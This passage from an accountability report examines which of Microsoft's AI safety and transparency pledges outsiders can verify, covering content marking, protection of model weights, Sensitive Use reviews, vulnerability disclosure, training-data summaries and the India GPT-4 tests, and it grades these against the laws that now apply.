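A person can check whether Bing Image Creator marks an image as AI-generated by creating one, downloading the original file and opening it with a tool that reads C2PA records. If the record is there, it should identify the image as AI-generated. If a fresh download has no record, the marking has failed for that image. The check requires the original file because a screenshot loses the record.

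The test can prove failure more easily than success. Ten correctly marked images show that the system worked ten times, but they are not evidence about other products, or about images made through Foundry by a customer who removes the record afterwards. The White House commitment is also wider than Microsoft's pledge about two image tools, since it covers audio and calls for tools that let people find out whether a company's system made a particular piece of content.

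In 2026, three years after making the wider commitment, Microsoft did not list the products that already mark their content, so an outsider has to test every product separately.

### Protecting model weights

Weights are the numerical values that a model learns in training. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, which is why the White House commitments cover them.

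In July 2023, Microsoft pledged to encrypt model weights in storage and while moving them between machines, "where applicable". Ten months later, it stated in its first transparency report that it did so for products that use pre-trained models. The two statements are nearly identical apart from the tense, so readers learn that Microsoft considers the pledge fulfilled but get no facts they could use to check this.

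In its 2026 passage on securing AI development, Microsoft described better handling of access credentials and sensitive data, along with automated scanning. It didn't mention model weights. These may fall under "sensitive data", or Microsoft may have seen no reason to repeat itself.

A publicly known theft would show that the protection had failed, but Microsoft might still have invested heavily in it and lost to a skilled attacker. The absence of a known theft shows little, because a company might not notice one or might keep it quiet. Wang and colleagues gave Microsoft a point for limiting access to weights, but they scored what companies had disclosed and didn't test the companies' security.

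Secrecy is reasonable here, because a detailed description of the defences would help an attacker. An auditor could inspect them privately and publish a conclusion. Until that happens, outsiders can't check whether Microsoft is keeping the promise. They also can't check another of the 2023 pledges, to write a safety plan before starting to train any highly capable model, because such a plan is an internal document. The short entry on MAI-Thinking-1 in the 2026 report doesn't mention one.

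### Reviewing every Sensitive Use

The Responsible AI Standard requires a review before release for any product that meets a Sensitive Use criterion. A single missed product would break this promise, but missed products are hard for outsiders to detect because the published totals include only the cases that teams submitted.

Case studies can confirm that Microsoft reviewed individual products, such as Copilot Health and Copilot Cowork. But the reports contain no register of reviewed products where a hospital, for example, could look up a particular clinical product. If a product is absent from the case studies, that doesn't show whether Microsoft reviewed it.

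A register would solve only part of the problem, because the criteria depend on judgment. Microsoft applies them to "foreseeable use or misuse". An employer could use a general-purpose assistant to rank job applicants, which could affect their life opportunities. If that use counts as foreseeable, almost every general-purpose assistant needs a review; otherwise, far fewer do. Microsoft and an outsider could look at the same list of products and disagree about which ones the reviewers had missed.

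In item 14 of its 2023 pledges, Microsoft promised to back a similar idea, a national registry of high-risk AI systems, open for inspection, so that people could learn where such systems are in use. Microsoft could publish its own list without waiting for a government registry. It would have to keep some projects for individual customers confidential, but it could list products on general sale.

### The annual report

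Microsoft has published one transparency report each calendar year since 2024, so it has kept its promise by the most natural reading of "annual". Each report also contains the case studies and the description of its governance that the company said it would include.

The timing has slipped, however. If every future gap lasted fourteen months, about as long as the latest one, the next two reports would appear in November 2027 and January 2029, with none in 2028.

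The pledge also said the reports would inform the public about Microsoft's "performance" in managing AI safely. That word is too vague to grade because the pledge named no measures, so Microsoft can satisfy it with whichever ones it chooses. A training completion rate counts as performance, and so does the share of launches that met every requirement, which Microsoft hasn't published.

### Disclosing vulnerabilities

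The pledge on vulnerabilities refers to the public catalogue of CVE numbers. Anyone can search it and confirm, for example, that Microsoft disclosed EchoLeak.

The gap in Copilot's audit logs is harder to judge. Microsoft decided not to disclose it, so customers didn't hear about the fault from the company at the time. Microsoft probably still kept its pledge to "disclose vulnerabilities", because it pledged to do so "in accordance with" its own process, which, as the company explained it to Zack Korman, did not require a CVE number for this fault.

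The catalogue also can't show what is missing from it. People learned of the omission because Korman wrote about it. A researcher could count the AI flaws that received numbers in 2025 and compare the total with the 600 or more cases Microsoft reported for that year. But a low share would prove little, because many of those cases fell outside Microsoft's definition of a vulnerability.

### Training data: a promise with a date

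The 2025 report contains a rare statement about the future with a deadline. Microsoft wrote that it planned to publish new information "in the second half of 2025" about the content used to train its general-purpose AI (GPAI) models, which can perform a wide range of tasks. It cited upcoming regulation as one of the reasons.

Microsoft published its next transparency report well after that deadline, so the information had to appear elsewhere. In 2026, it wrote that it had published data summaries before 1 January 2026, when California's training data law, AB 2013, took effect. It named the models MAI-Image-1 and Phi-4-Reasoning as examples.

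Microsoft (2025) dated the Phi-4-Reasoning summary 24 November 2025, within the promised half-year but almost seven months after the model's release on 30 April.

The training data summary for MAI-Image-1 is harder to find. When Microsoft announced the model in October 2025, heise online's *MAI-Image-1* noted that the training data was unknown. The 2026 report has two endnotes labelled as the model's data summary, but they give different addresses. One leads to a summary for Phi-4, a language model that Microsoft released a year earlier. This is probably a clerical error, but a reader who tried only that link would not find the right summary.

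Other summaries suggest that Microsoft was catching up before the California deadline. The Phi-4 summary is also dated 24 November, more than eleven months after the model's release (Microsoft, 2025). The Phi-2 summary followed on 4 December, almost two years after that model's release (Microsoft, 2025). Two more followed on 10 December, one covering eight versions of Phi-3 (Microsoft, 2025) and the other covering a version of Phi-4 that also handles images and sound (Microsoft, 2025).

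Microsoft provided data summaries for later models without a delay. Its *Data Summary for MAI-Image-2* (2026) has the same date as the model's release. Microsoft dated the summary for MAI-Thinking-1 12 August 2026, the day the model went on the market in the EU, although selected customers elsewhere had been using it since June.

### What the summaries contain

The summaries for Phi-4-Reasoning and MAI-Image-2, the successor to MAI-Image-1, show how much the quality varies.

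| Question | Phi-4-Reasoning, November 2025 | MAI-Image-2, March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How much data? | 1 billion to 1 trillion tokens of text | 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens of text; more than 1 billion images |
| Which large public datasets? | None named | Wikipedia |
| Did Microsoft use web crawlers? | Question absent | Yes, Bingbot, from February 2024 to January 2026 |
| Private data from third parties, outside commercial licences? | "This information cannot be provided" | Yes, images; the sources are confidential |
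| Personal data? | Microsoft "follows all relevant laws" | No direct question |
| Data from users of Microsoft's services? | Question absent | No |
| Material under copyright, trademark or patent? | Microsoft follows the law | Yes |
| AI-generated data? | Yes, including answers written by OpenAI's o3-mini | Yes, including about 1,000 image captions by GPT-4o |

Several entries for Phi-4-Reasoning don't answer the question. Asked whether it had trained the model on personal data, Microsoft replied that it follows the relevant laws, which doesn't show whether it had. Asked about private data from third parties, it wrote that the underlying data was unavailable, giving "loss, corruption, or other access limitations" as examples, even though the model was only seven months old. The Phi-4 summary contains the same reply.

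The entries for MAI-Image-2 are more useful. They show that Microsoft trained the model on copyrighted images and that its crawler collected pictures from the web for almost two years. Microsoft says it left out sites that had opted out, but a photographer still can't find out whether it used a particular website. The summary describes the most heavily used domains as a mix of image hosts, social platforms, shops and regional portals, without naming any.

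The quantities are vague partly because of the form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets the format for the EU, and the MAI-Image-2 summary follows it closely, with ticked boxes for broad ranges. A text corpus of 2 billion tokens would fall in the same range as one of 9 trillion.

Independent researchers at Trinity College Dublin's AI Accountability Lab have graded some of these summaries on transparency, including clarity and completeness, and on usefulness to the people they are meant to serve. The lab's *Phi-4* (2026) gave Microsoft's summary a D for transparency (33 percent) and an F for usefulness (25 percent). The lab found whole sections missing and called the reply about personal data neither relevant nor clear. Its *MAI-Image-2* (2026) gave the newer summary a C+ for transparency (70 percent) and a D+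 for usefulness (46 percent).

A C+ is ordinary for a large company. According to AI Accountability Lab's *GPAI Training Transparency*, which covers 80 summaries, OpenAI's recent models mostly have the same two grades as MAI-Image-2, and Anthropic's are similar or slightly lower. Smaller developers such as Pleias and the Swiss AI Initiative got the highest grades, so fuller answers are possible. Phi-4 has the only F in the table. The lab hasn't yet graded Phi-4-Reasoning, and its lists don't include MAI-Image-1. The lab also lists one Microsoft model, VITRA, as needing a summary, but its researchers could not find one.

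Microsoft met its deadline, at least for the Phi models, but the first summaries left out much of what a reader would want to know. Microsoft had promised information "detailing" the training content, and these summaries give little detail.

Outsiders can test other claims when Microsoft publishes more detailed documents. Microsoft advertised MAI-Thinking-1 as trained on clean, commercially licensed data. The developer Simon Willison read the model's technical report and found that the training material included 24.2 billion pages from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, according to WinBuzzer's *Training Details For Microsoft New In-House AI Models* (2026). Microsoft's crawler obeys website owners who opt out, but not opting out doesn't grant a licence. WinBuzzer wrote in June that Microsoft had not reconciled the two descriptions.

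### What the law now adds

Data summaries exist in their present form largely because laws require them. Other laws produce further documents, though some go only to regulators.

| Rule | What becomes public | What stays with regulators or business customers |
|---|---|---|
| AB 2013 (California) | A summary of the training data | Nothing further |
| SB 53 (California) | A safety framework; a report on each new frontier model | Reports of critical safety incidents; summaries of risks from models used inside the company |
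| EU AI Act, training content | A summary on the Commission's template | Nothing further under this rule |
| EU code of practice, transparency chapter | Contact details; publishing more is optional | Technical documentation for the EU's AI Office on request, and a part of it for companies that build on the model |
| EU code of practice, safety and security chapter | Shortened versions of the main documents, where needed to deal with the risks | The full safety framework, a report on each model, and reports of serious incidents |

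AB 2013 applies to generative AI released since the start of 2022, which explains why Microsoft went back to a model as old as Phi-2. The law requires developers to state whether their datasets include copyrighted material or personal information. Microsoft replied that it follows the law, without saying whether its datasets include either. A court or regulator would have to decide whether that reply meets the requirement.

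The EU rule has a similar purpose. *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models* (Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz, 2026) explains that the summaries should help people exercise their rights, especially over copyright and personal data. The duty began in August 2025, and the EU has been able to enforce it since 2 August 2026. The AI Office is now investigating whether companies comply, according to AI Accountability Lab, and they risk fines if they don't.

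WilmerHale's *European Commission Releases Mandatory Template for Public Disclosure of AI Training Data* explains that companies can choose whether to sign the EU code of practice to show that they meet the AI Act, whereas the summary of training content is compulsory. Microsoft states in the MAI-Image-2 summary that it has signed the code.

SB 53 took effect at the start of 2026 and is potentially the most useful of these laws for checking safety promises. For each new frontier model, a large developer must publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessment results and say how far outside evaluators were involved. In its Frontier Governance Framework, Microsoft makes similar promises but leaves itself more discretion. The law also forbids materially false statements about catastrophic risks and protects employees who report those risks.

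But SB 53 covers only the largest models. By the rough estimate given earlier, MAI-Thinking-1 probably falls far below the law's threshold, and it may also fall below the lower EU threshold above which the code's safety chapter normally applies. For now, the strictest rules probably lead to more documents about the OpenAI models that Microsoft sells than about the models it builds.

The public will also see little of the incident reports. California's Office of Emergency Services is to publish an anonymised yearly summary from 2027, so readers won't be able to identify Microsoft. Regulators may soon know how many serious incidents the company has had, a number its transparency reports don't give.

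The companies meant the White House commitments to last only until regulation took over, so Microsoft could argue that the new EU and California rules have replaced some of them. If so, a model below the legal thresholds might be subject to neither the rules nor the commitments, even though the 2023 commitments would previously have covered it.

### How the India tests became public

In June 2024 Kevin Roose of The New York Times reported a possible breach of an internal safety rule at Microsoft. *OpenAI Insiders Warn of a 'Reckless' Race for Dominance* said that Microsoft had tested a new version of its Bing search engine in India in 2022. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI employee, said he had heard that it contained an unreleased version of GPT-4 and that Microsoft had not obtained approval from a safety board the two companies ran together. Microsoft's spokesman, Frank Shaw, at first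 denied that the tests had used any OpenAI model. After the article appeared, Microsoft corrected this and confirmed that it had run small tests with an early version of the model that became GPT-4, and that the board had not reviewed them beforehand. The tests did not break the July 2023 commitments, because they took place earlier, and they also came before the period that the first transparency report covers. But they concerned the same kind of promise as the Sensitive Use rule, that a review comes before release, and the public learned of the lapse only because someone with inside knowledge spoke to a reporter. In 2026 Microsoft reported that it had updated its whistleblower policy and process, partly to address concerns about AI.
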